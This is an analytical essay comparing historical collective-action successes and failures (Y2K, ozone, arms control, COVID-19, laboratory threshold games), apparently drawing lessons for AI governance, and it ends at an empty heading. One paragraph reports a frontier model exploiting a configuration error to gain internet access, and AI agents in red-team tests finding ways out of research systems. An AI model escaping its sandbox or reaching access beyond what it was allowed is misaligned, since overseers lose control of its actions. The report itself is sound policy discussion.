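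In February 1998, President Bill Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen. The council ran more than 20 working groups with industry. A congressional subcommittee graded government departments on report cards. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that 21 per cent of the main federal agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9 per cent in December 1999. Britain set up a task force to alert companies, and the next government created a better-funded one.

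In December 1998 the United Nations brought together officials from about 120 countries. Koskinen later said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". They agreed that they needed a central body, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 with World Bank funding. The center did not repair anything itself, but it reported sending bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). American and Russian officers also watched missile-warning data together in Colorado over the new year, in case a computer fault looked like an attack.

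Shared knowledge and better tools made repairs much cheaper. In 1996, estimates for repairing large business programs were $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998. Instead the cost fell to a few cents. At 5 cents a line, repairing a 500,000-line program would have cost $25,000, compared with $500,000 to $1 million at the 1996 estimates.

### What it cost

Nobody kept a full count of the spending, but *Y2K Aftermath* gives several estimates for the United States. The Commerce Department put the total at about $100 billion. Among market research firms, IDC put it at $134 billion and Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center estimated that private organisations had spent $200 billion.

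These estimates are rough. Many organisations assumed a dollar per line of code, which was far more than late repairs cost. The totals also include new computers that companies would have bought anyway a year or two later.

### What failed

On 1 January 2000 the Pentagon lost the use of one of its satellite intelligence systems, which was not fully working again until 3 January. Thomas says a botched repair caused the failure. Equipment that warns of dangerous winds near airports failed at eight American sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, and some shops' card systems charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase.

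The worst known failure was in Britain, where a computer system used by nine hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. No one found the mistake until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

Counts of failures are a poor guide to how countries did. Germany, Britain and 30 other countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although news services had reported some in those countries. According to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan made institutions report anything that might be a Y2K fault, while most countries probably passed on only serious ones. Sources disagree even about nuclear plants. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns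 in four countries, but the Senate committee lists only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants, along with a few problems abroad. Still, there were no long power cuts or banking collapses, which would have been impossible to hide.

### Italy and the small firms

The best evidence that much of the repair work was unnecessary comes from places that did little of it. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who thinks most of the money was wasted, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had only scattered problems, such as the loss of a Bari court's 1999 data. Many small American firms had also done little, and few reported failures. Forecasts for Japan were wrong too. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked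 world faces 'Y2K'* had reported a forecast that half of Japanese companies would suffer a "mission-critical failure", compared with 15 per cent in the United States.

Italy did do some work. IDC estimated that the country spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. (The number of telephone lines is a crude measure of how much computer equipment a country had.) But the United States had started years earlier, and IDC's estimate of total US spending, $134 billion, comes to about $780 per line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States and had a similar result.

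Lower dependence on computers explains some of this. Small firms could often manage with paper for a few days, and poor countries had fewer systems to fail. But this doesn't explain Italy, which was rich and used computers widely. Quiggin adds that countries with older equipment should have suffered more, because old programs were the most likely to use two digits for the year.

A better explanation for Italy is that it benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A company that corrected its software or telephone equipment for American customers could sell the same version to Italians. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices' systems, and late starters could use tools and test results that others had paid for. Quiggin replies that this cannot be right if engineers had to check every device, and that if it is right, Australia should have waited too. The first point is a fair criticism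 of the more alarming official advice, but engineers who had tested one model of lift controller could tell its other owners whether it was safe. The second point holds for a single country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to use.

Quick repairs also helped. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced a Y2K failure, and the public had noticed almost none of these failures. Quiggin argues that most organisations should have fixed systems only when they failed, except for a few critical ones. That works well when faults are rare. A bank with ten programmers, each needing two days per fault, could clear ten faults in two days, but 500 would take 100 working days. Other organisations would have been trying to hire the same programmers. People also can't fix a failure until they notice it, as the Down's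 syndrome tests show.

The danger was also overstated, especially for embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001 per cent. If there were 7 billion embedded systems in the world, as the British government estimated for 1996, the earlier rate implied at least 140 million failures and the later one about 70,000. The most frightening forecasts, such as those of long power cuts, depended heavily on these chips failing. By December 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center expected only a moderate impact (Government Executive, 1999).

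Few people had a reason to question the spending. Managers risked blame and a lawsuit if they did too little, and could say the work had succeeded even if they did too much. Quiggin thinks this is partly why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. Some suppliers added to the spending by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it.

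Quiggin says the evidence was clear by mid-1999, because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. By then it was too late to save most of the money. By IDC's figures, the United States had done about three-quarters of its spending before 1999, and it spent another $34 billion that year.

Italy did little while other countries did a lot, so its experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted. In that case, many billing, payroll and banking systems would probably have failed in the same few weeks, and clearing up would have been slow and expensive. Even then, long power cuts and a general collapse seem unlikely. Y2K was probably a serious economic problem that people largely prevented, but not a catastrophe on the scale of a major war or famine.

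### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that when prevention succeeds, people never see the harm, so they may conclude that the danger was imaginary. *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) illustrates this with a parable about a German town that pays for expensive rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they have paid for nothing. Thomas says people now use Y2K as a reason to ignore experts' warnings about climate change.

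The paradox is a good reply to anyone who calls Y2K a hoax just because little happened. But a quiet new year in the United States was not evidence that the repairs had worked either. Soon afterwards, Koskinen said that without the previous two years' work "the world as we knew it would end", a claim that events in well-prepared countries could not have disproved.

Y2K only partly fits the paradox. Engineers fixed thousands of faults in business software, so the public never saw the failures those faults would have caused. When engineers checked embedded chips, they mostly found no faults, so there was much less to prevent.

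The argument has made little progress since. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that almost nobody has changed their mind. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. Organisations could have learned more at little cost by keeping copies of their unrepaired programs, running them on spare machines in January 2000 and counting what broke.

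## What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the earlier cases with one failure, the first year of COVID-19, and one partial failure, the climate negotiations.

| Case | Type of problem | Decisive actors | Cost of acting | Substitute or remedy | Checking on others | Warning event | Years from warning to action | Evidence that action mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
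| Smallpox | Weakest-link | 31 countries with the disease, two main donors | About $300 million | Vaccine | Moderate | None | 9 (1958–67) | Strong |
| Green Revolution | Single-best-effort, then national | Two foundations, a few governments | Low | New seed | Not needed | Failed monsoons, 1965–66 | Under 1, after 20 years of breeding | Strong for yields, weak for famine |
| Ozone | Aggregate-effort, mutual restraint | About 15 manufacturers, a few governments | Low | Partly ready | Moderate | Antarctic hole, 1985 | 13 from the first paper, 2 from the hole | Strong for chemistry, moderate for the treaty |
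| Nuclear hotline | Coordination | 2 | Very low | Not needed | Easy | Cuban crisis, 1962 | Under 1 | Weak |
| Test ban of 1963 | Mutual restraint | 3 | Low | Underground tests | Easy | Bikini test, 1954 | 9 | Moderate |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mutual restraint, coordination | Two superpowers, states able to build a bomb | High for some | Alliances | Moderate | China's test, 1964 | 4 | Moderate |
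| Nuclear arms cuts | Mutual restraint | 2 | Moderate | Remaining weapons | Hard without inspectors | None clear | Not applicable | Weak |
| Biological weapons | Mutual restraint | 3 | Low for Washington | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Sheep deaths in Utah, 1968 | 4 | Weak |
| Chemical weapons | Mutual restraint | Two main holders | High | Other weapons | Good for stockpiles | Halabja, 1988 | 5 | Moderate |
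| Recombinant DNA | Mutual restraint | A few laboratories and funders | Months of delay | Weakened bacteria | Fairly easy | None | 3 (1971–74) | Strong that little would have happened |
| Year 2000 problem | Separate repairs, some coordination | Very many organisations | $200–500 billion | Repairs | Easy | None, but a fixed date | 3 (1995–98) | Moderate for disruption, weak for catastrophe |
| Climate change | Aggregate-effort | Several large emitters | High | Good for electricity, poorer elsewhere | Moderate | No single event | 27 to the Paris Agreement (1988–2015) | Weak so far |
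| COVID-19, first year | Weakest-link, then sharing | Nearly every government | Very high | No vaccine until December 2020 | Hard | SARS, 2003 | 2 to new reporting rules (2005) | Strong for some countries, weak for joint action |

The years run from a prominent warning to the first main agreement or programme. The entries for cost, checking and evidence are rough judgements. Mirror life is missing because nobody knows yet how that case will end.

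The best guide to whether a case succeeded or failed is how much of the benefit each decisive party got from its own effort. The table shows this only indirectly, and no single column separates the successes from the failures.

### Climate change as a test

Having few decisive actors helps less than the ozone case suggests. The Baruch Plan needed agreement between only two governments and still failed, while Y2K involved a huge number of organisations and most of the important ones fixed their systems on time. In November 2014, China and the United States announced climate targets together, which helped to produce the Paris Agreement a year later. But each had chosen a target that suited it, and together they produce only about two-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases.

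The bigger obstacle is free riding. If a country would suffer a tenth of the world's climate damage, spending $1 billion on emissions cuts that prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide leaves it $500 million worse off. By contrast, the American government estimated that protecting the ozone layer would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if the country acted alone.

Substitutes reduce this loss by making action cheaper. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become much cheaper since the 1990s, partly because Germany and China subsidised them for their own reasons, and buyers everywhere benefited. Projections of future warming have come down as a result, so climate policy has not failed completely. But steel, cement, aviation and farming are harder to clean up, and an oil company cannot give up oil as easily as DuPont gave up a product that made up 2 per cent of its sales.

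Verification does less to explain the success or failure of climate agreements than of weapons agreements. Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, but this has not persuaded many of them to make expensive cuts. Checking matters most when cheating could endanger the parties that kept their word. A country that secretly burns more coal gives its neighbours a grievance but does not leave them open to attack, as secret weapons could. The superpowers would not have destroyed their last chemical weapons without inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors.

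### The first year of COVID-19

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases. Governments then took different approaches. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, contrasts Sweden's mostly voluntary measures with China's compulsory quarantines and mass screening. It cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide over the whole pandemic.

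Related viruses cause SARS and COVID-19, but health workers contained only SARS, within months in 2003, mainly because people with SARS mostly became infectious after they fell ill. Health workers could therefore find and isolate them, as they had with smallpox. Many people passed on COVID-19 before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill. The WHO's weakness explains less of the difference, because the WHO helped to contain SARS with less formal authority than it had by 2020. Governments did not strengthen their duty to report outbreaks until 2005.

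Governments also did much better at supporting Covid-19 vaccine development than at sharing vaccines and medical supplies. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies had effective vaccines before the end of the year. Developing a vaccine is a single-best-effort problem, in which one success is enough, and rich governments paid for it because they wanted doses for their own people. They mostly refused to share those doses because their own voters would have had to wait. By April 2020, about 80 countries had also restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods.

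This comparison is better evidence than one between smallpox and climate change, for example, because the disease, the year and most of the leaders were the same. Governments contributed generously where they would benefit directly, but cooperated badly where most of the benefit went to others.

### The problem with studying successes

A list of successes cannot show what caused them. Suppose the world faced 100 serious dangers, and an alarming event drew attention to 80 of them. Governments prevented a quarter of the disasters in each group, or 20 of the 80 and 5 of the other 20. Someone who studied only the 25 successes would find that an alarming event came before 20 of them and might conclude that such events helped prevent disasters, even though they made no difference to the success rate.

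Adding climate change and COVID-19 helps, but two famous failures are not a representative sample of failures. The table also leaves out dangers that faded before anyone acted, and problems that a few officials solved so early that nobody wrote about them. The nuclear cases have an additional bias because a war in 1962 would have left few historians to study it, so we may mistake luck for good management.

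One way round this is to look for attempts instead of successes. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) searched for people who had acted at least 15 years ahead on a new kind of danger, when leading scientists were mostly unconcerned and there was little chance to learn by trial and error. Three of the four fairly good examples it found involved Leo Szilard. Besides urging colleagues to withhold their results, he patented the nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep the patent secret. The fourth was H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which imagined atomic weapons, though Wells may not have been trying to prevent anything.

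Four examples are too few to tell whether such successes are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail. If few people try, there may be neglected opportunities, but if many try and fail, pessimism about the next attempt would be reasonable.

The larger survey that AI Impacts published in 2020 does not resolve this either, because it measured how far ahead people had looked but did not test whether looking further ahead went with better results. About two-thirds of each case's score depended on how early people acted and how little feedback they had. The Moscow–Washington hotline scored only 3.9 out of 10, largely because the two governments were responding to a crisis that had already happened. This makes the hotline a poor example of foresight, but does not mean that it failed.

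Its most useful finding is that people nearly always had some feedback. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8 out of 10, and no case scored above 7. Even the Swiss, who built mountain defences against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. Most of the successes in the table fit this pattern. For example, the members of the ozone treaty kept tightening it.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

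A warning event does not always change minds about a distant danger, although people who want governments to act often expect it to. Two nuclear accidents seven years apart had very different results.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened the rules on training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and read the reports, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

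A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can ask for help and provide it.

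Governments wanted a treaty after Chernobyl because the harm had crossed borders. Three Mile Island had exposed American failings that the United States could correct by itself. Chernobyl contaminated land across much of Europe, and the countries affected had learned of the accident from their own instruments.

After Chernobyl, negotiators finished two conventions in five months in 1986, helped by an institution and guidelines that already existed. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's technical staff. After Three Mile Island, the agency's experts had also drawn up voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents, published in 1984 and 1985. The negotiators turned these into binding conventions. Three Mile Island therefore contributed to the conventions, but only after Chernobyl had given governments a reason to sign them.

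The notification and assistance conventions were modest, since neither required anyone to make a reactor safer. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The IAEA was still available, but less of the harm crossed borders, and the two earlier conventions already existed.

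Three accidents are too few to show which difference mattered most. Politics in Moscow may have helped too, because Mikhail Gorbachev was beginning to allow more openness and the secrecy over Chernobyl had embarrassed his government.

### Banks, ransomware and the pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from three later crises. They think the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, the necessary institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries could act quickly. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

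In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Little changed internationally, which they attribute to the lack of an international body responsible for such attacks.

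The paper argues that COVID-19 led to so little lasting cooperation because governments disputed where the virus came from, people distrusted experts, and the WHO could not enforce anything. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but according to the paper, important parts, including those on sharing vaccines, are missing or non-binding.

The paper's conditions are plausible, but it derives them from the same three cases they are supposed to explain. Some also fit those cases less well than the paper suggests. The financial crisis did not hurt everyone equally, since China's economy kept growing quickly and Australia avoided a recession. COVID-19 harmed every major power, and an international institution already had procedures for declaring an emergency.

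How much governments had to give up explains the different outcomes after Chernobyl and during the pandemic at least as well as the strength of the institutions does. After Chernobyl, governments only had to promise to send warnings and cooperate on emergency help, while during the pandemic they would have had to give away scarce supplies as their own citizens were dying. The WHO's lack of enforcement powers doesn't fully explain the difference, because the IAEA could not force anyone to sign a convention in 1986 either.

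### Agreements without a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues say that international systems of rules have rarely emerged from foresight alone. One important exception is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, including seven that claimed parts of the continent. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, sets the territorial claims aside without settling them, and lets the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while refusing most inspections at home.

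The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the Moon. It did not follow a disaster, though countries had a warning of sorts in July 1962, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and the radiation damaged several satellites.

The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty required little sacrifice. No country had an army in Antarctica, and an orbiting bomb had few advantages over a missile on the ground. Governments can more easily agree to ban something before anyone has built an industry or a military plan around it. The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty had also gained practice at working together there through a joint scientific programme in 1957 and 1958.

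Acting early is not enough if the parties expect to want what they are giving up. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put the mining of the Moon under international control, long before anyone could mine it. None of the countries that launch their own astronauts has joined.

Warning events therefore seem to matter most when action is expensive or powerful groups oppose it. They can make governments willing to accept larger sacrifices, but the effect fades, so it helps to have a proposal already drafted. Without such an event, governments have mostly agreed to measures that required little of them.

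### Games with a threshold

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Researchers can do this more easily in a laboratory, where they change one feature of a game and keep the rest the same.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group has to collect €120 by the end. If it succeeds, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it fails, they have a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all of it, depending on the version.

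With a 90 per cent risk, each player should want the group to succeed. If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20 for certain, but if nobody pays, each keeps an average of only €4. Yet IPS, a news agency, reported that only five of the ten groups facing this risk reached the target, all of them narrowly. Players began by contributing, then some stopped and hoped the others would make up the difference.

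Failure is less surprising in the other versions. With a 50 per cent risk, paying nothing leaves an average of €20, the same as cooperating. With a 10 per cent risk, it leaves an average of €36, so a group's refusal to pay is sensible. The danger has to be large enough to justify the cost, as it was for ozone.

The players in that experiment all started with the same amount of money, whereas countries differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version with starting sums between €20 and €60 and found that the players shared the burden unfairly.

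Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players do not know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. Groups of ten played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Ten groups played each version of the game.

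When players knew that avoiding the loss required 150 chips, 80 per cent of groups succeeded. When they knew only a range for the number required, 40 per cent of groups succeeded with a range of 145 to 155, and none did with the wider ranges of 140 to 160, 135 to 165 and 100 to 200.

The payoffs explain this sudden change. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1 in 100. The chip is then worth €0.20 to the player who buys it, including the €0.05 return, which justifies buying a cheap chip but not an expensive one. If everyone buys only cheap chips, the group stops at 100 and almost certainly fails. With a range of 140 to 160, an extra chip is worth €0.80, still less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. With a range of 145 to 155, it is worth €1.55, so players have a reason to buy expensive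 chips once the group is close enough. For the group as a whole, the expensive chips were worth buying in every version.

### A warning halfway through

Scientists might narrow the uncertainty about a danger as it gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether that would come too late. In their game, which was much like Milinski's, 240 people played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 per cent of any remaining money if the group failed. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but pledges were not binding.

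Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, ten of these received a wide warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, ten received a narrow warning that it was between $108 and $132, and ten learned nothing more. To compare all the groups, the researchers counted how many had collected at least $120.

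| What the group knew | Groups that collected $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning after round five | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning after round five | 70% | 61% |

The rise from 30 to 70 per cent looks impressive, but it was not statistically significant. Even if the narrow warning had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 18 per cent of such experiments. There is firmer evidence that the warning changed what people paid. In the last five rounds, groups that received it contributed significantly more than groups that received none. (The comparison with the exact threshold is a little weaker, because the researchers tested those groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random.)

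Even the groups with a narrow warning tended to take a needless risk. They could have eliminated the risk by collecting $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten groups did. Most aimed for about $120, which left an even chance of failure. A player who pays $20 towards $120 ends up with $11 on average, while one who pays $22 towards $132 keeps $18.

Hurlstone and colleagues cautiously suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold before people cooperate. Their groups did fairly well at 10 per cent, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's game every group failed when the threshold was within 7 per cent of its expected value, so the two experiments do not really support a common figure.

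Cooperation depends on whether one more contribution is worth its cost to the person making it. In Hurlstone's game, a player with $20 left could lose $18 of it, so an extra dollar was worth about $0.75 after the narrow warning and $0.25 after the wide one. If the group was equally likely to succeed or fail, giving that dollar cost the player only about $0.55, because most of it would be lost anyway if the group failed. With a larger penalty or cheaper contributions, people could cooperate under more uncertainty.

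Other versions of the game suggest that communication helps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds and three others pay nothing, which left the second group richer. Once players could choose how much to pay, the richer ones kept paying less. Groups succeeded much more often when players could announce how much they intended to give, because the richer players could promise to catch up.

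These experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can discourage people from cooperating even when they all want to avoid the loss. Cooperation also broke down roughly where the theory predicted from the payoffs, which supports its explanation. The percentages are no guide to how likely a real treaty is to succeed, because the players, many of them students, were risking small sums that the experimenters had given them, and a count based on ten results can easily be off by two or three.

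Unlike the players, a government spends other people's money, answers to voters and companies that disagree with each other, and may leave office long before the harm arrives. It also has more options, such as the trade restrictions that drew countries into the ozone treaty. The players believed what the experimenters told them about the threshold, whereas some politicians did not trust the scientists who warned their governments about climate change and COVID-19.

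## What the cases imply for preventing harm from AI

People fear that criminals might use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, that a military system might start a fight nobody wanted, and that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. No single historical case covers all of these harms, because they involve different types of collective-action problem. Competing developers need mutual restraint. Keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them is a weakest-link problem if any developer can publish one for everyone to copy. Finding a reliable way to make AI safe is closer to a single-best-effort problem, since one good method could serve everybody.

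### Racing between developers

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Each could spend longer on testing, but a company that did so alone would risk losing customers and investors to its rivals.

Suppose there are two developers. If both hold back, each gains 10. If both race, each gains 12, because their products arrive sooner. If only one races, it gains 18 and the other gains 4. But each developer that races adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100, which reduces each developer's average gain by 3. With this risk included, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 6 each, though each would have got 10 if both had held back.

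The result depends on the size of the danger. If each developer that races adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, both do better by racing, and neither has a reason to want an agreement. If each adds more than 8 points, a developer should hold back whatever its rival does. Between 1 and 8 points, both developers want a limit that neither will adopt alone. Much of the argument about slowing AI down is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is.

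The United States gained from cutting the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, even if no other country cut them. An AI company has less reason to stop development on its own, because it counts only its own losses, and most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm own no part of the company.

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has behaved as if the danger were in the middle range. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry,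 and cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it loses a lot by slowing down alone.

Even willing AI companies might need the government's help to slow down together, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Congress eased antitrust worries ahead of the Year 2000 computer problem, but only so that companies could share information about their repairs.

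OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September it halted training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of its research systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming on 1 October. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

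These pauses show that a large developer can stop and restart training within weeks, but they are weak evidence that competitors can restrain each other. OpenAI was repairing its own systems, needed nothing from its rivals and lost little time. Its response resembled the American response to Three Mile Island more than a treaty, because the United States could also correct its own failings without needing agreement from others.

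On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have an independent committee of the board review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

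The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These measures affect how carefully the companies work but don't limit how fast. They might still make it easier to check compliance with a later limit, because AI auditors would get practice similar to what chemical companies got by rehearsing inspections in their own factories before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

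### Models that anyone can copy

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Publication lets researchers study the model and small companies build on it cheaply. But once one developer publishes a capable model, everyone can get it, even if all the other developers withhold theirs.

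Smallpox was also a weakest-link problem, but the countries where it persisted were suffering from it and mostly wanted help. A developer that publishes its weights gains users and prestige, while other people bear most of the harm from misuse. So sending money and experts to the party doing least, which worked for smallpox, would not be enough. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer precedent, since its members agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, while inspectors can still visit a reactor after it is sold.

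In comparing AI with earlier technologies, Vermeer gives the discouraging example of past US restrictions on exporting strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some standards also included weaker encryption for export, which left security flaws that people were still finding in 2015 and 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

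Comparing frontier AI to encryption may be too pessimistic. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and equipment. Governments and companies therefore have a better chance of controlling a model before anyone publishes it than afterwards. That chance shrinks as more developers catch up, so withholding a model mainly gives defenders time to prepare. If open models reach some dangerous ability a year after the leading models, defenders have a year to fix vulnerable software or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its computers would still be exposed for six months.

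Supporters of open models argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find faults that a company would miss or hide, and because it keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Vermeer cites a 2023 statement, hosted by Mozilla, that calls for "openness, transparency, and broad access". The supporters' argument is strong when defenders can repair faults faster than attackers can exploit them, as they often can in software. It is weaker for biological weapons, because defenders might have to protect everyone, while an attacker would need to succeed only once.

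### Safety methods worth sharing

Once someone discovers how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, others could adopt the method, as farmers adopted semi-dwarf wheat after breeders developed it. A single company or government could pay for the research without a treaty. Even rivals can want each other to use such methods, as when American officials wanted the Soviet Union to put coded locks on its nuclear weapons like those on American ones.

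More complicated methods are harder to share. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history describes a study by Ding of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A general test for dangerous behaviour in AI could be published in a paper, but helping a rival to secure its own models would mean learning how those models work. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models. That seems a sensible place to start, because they could do it without giving each other access to their systems.

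The comparison with wheat fails if safety methods make AI models slower or less useful. Farmers planted the new seed because it raised their yields, but developers would have a reason to avoid such a method. Even if one laboratory discovered it and made it available to everyone, each developer would be tempted to leave its use to the others. Farmers could also judge a variety by its next harvest, but a safety method that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones, and developers might not find out in time.

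Safer technology can increase the total danger if developers respond by moving faster. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues found that this can happen in a model of technology races. Suppose a new method cuts the chance that a release causes a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, and the developer responds by making three releases instead of one. The chance of at least one disaster then rises from 2 to about 3 per cent.

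Developers also cannot safely put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. He argues that AI secrets would leak too, even under similar security, so the leading team would have little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

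### An agreement to report incidents

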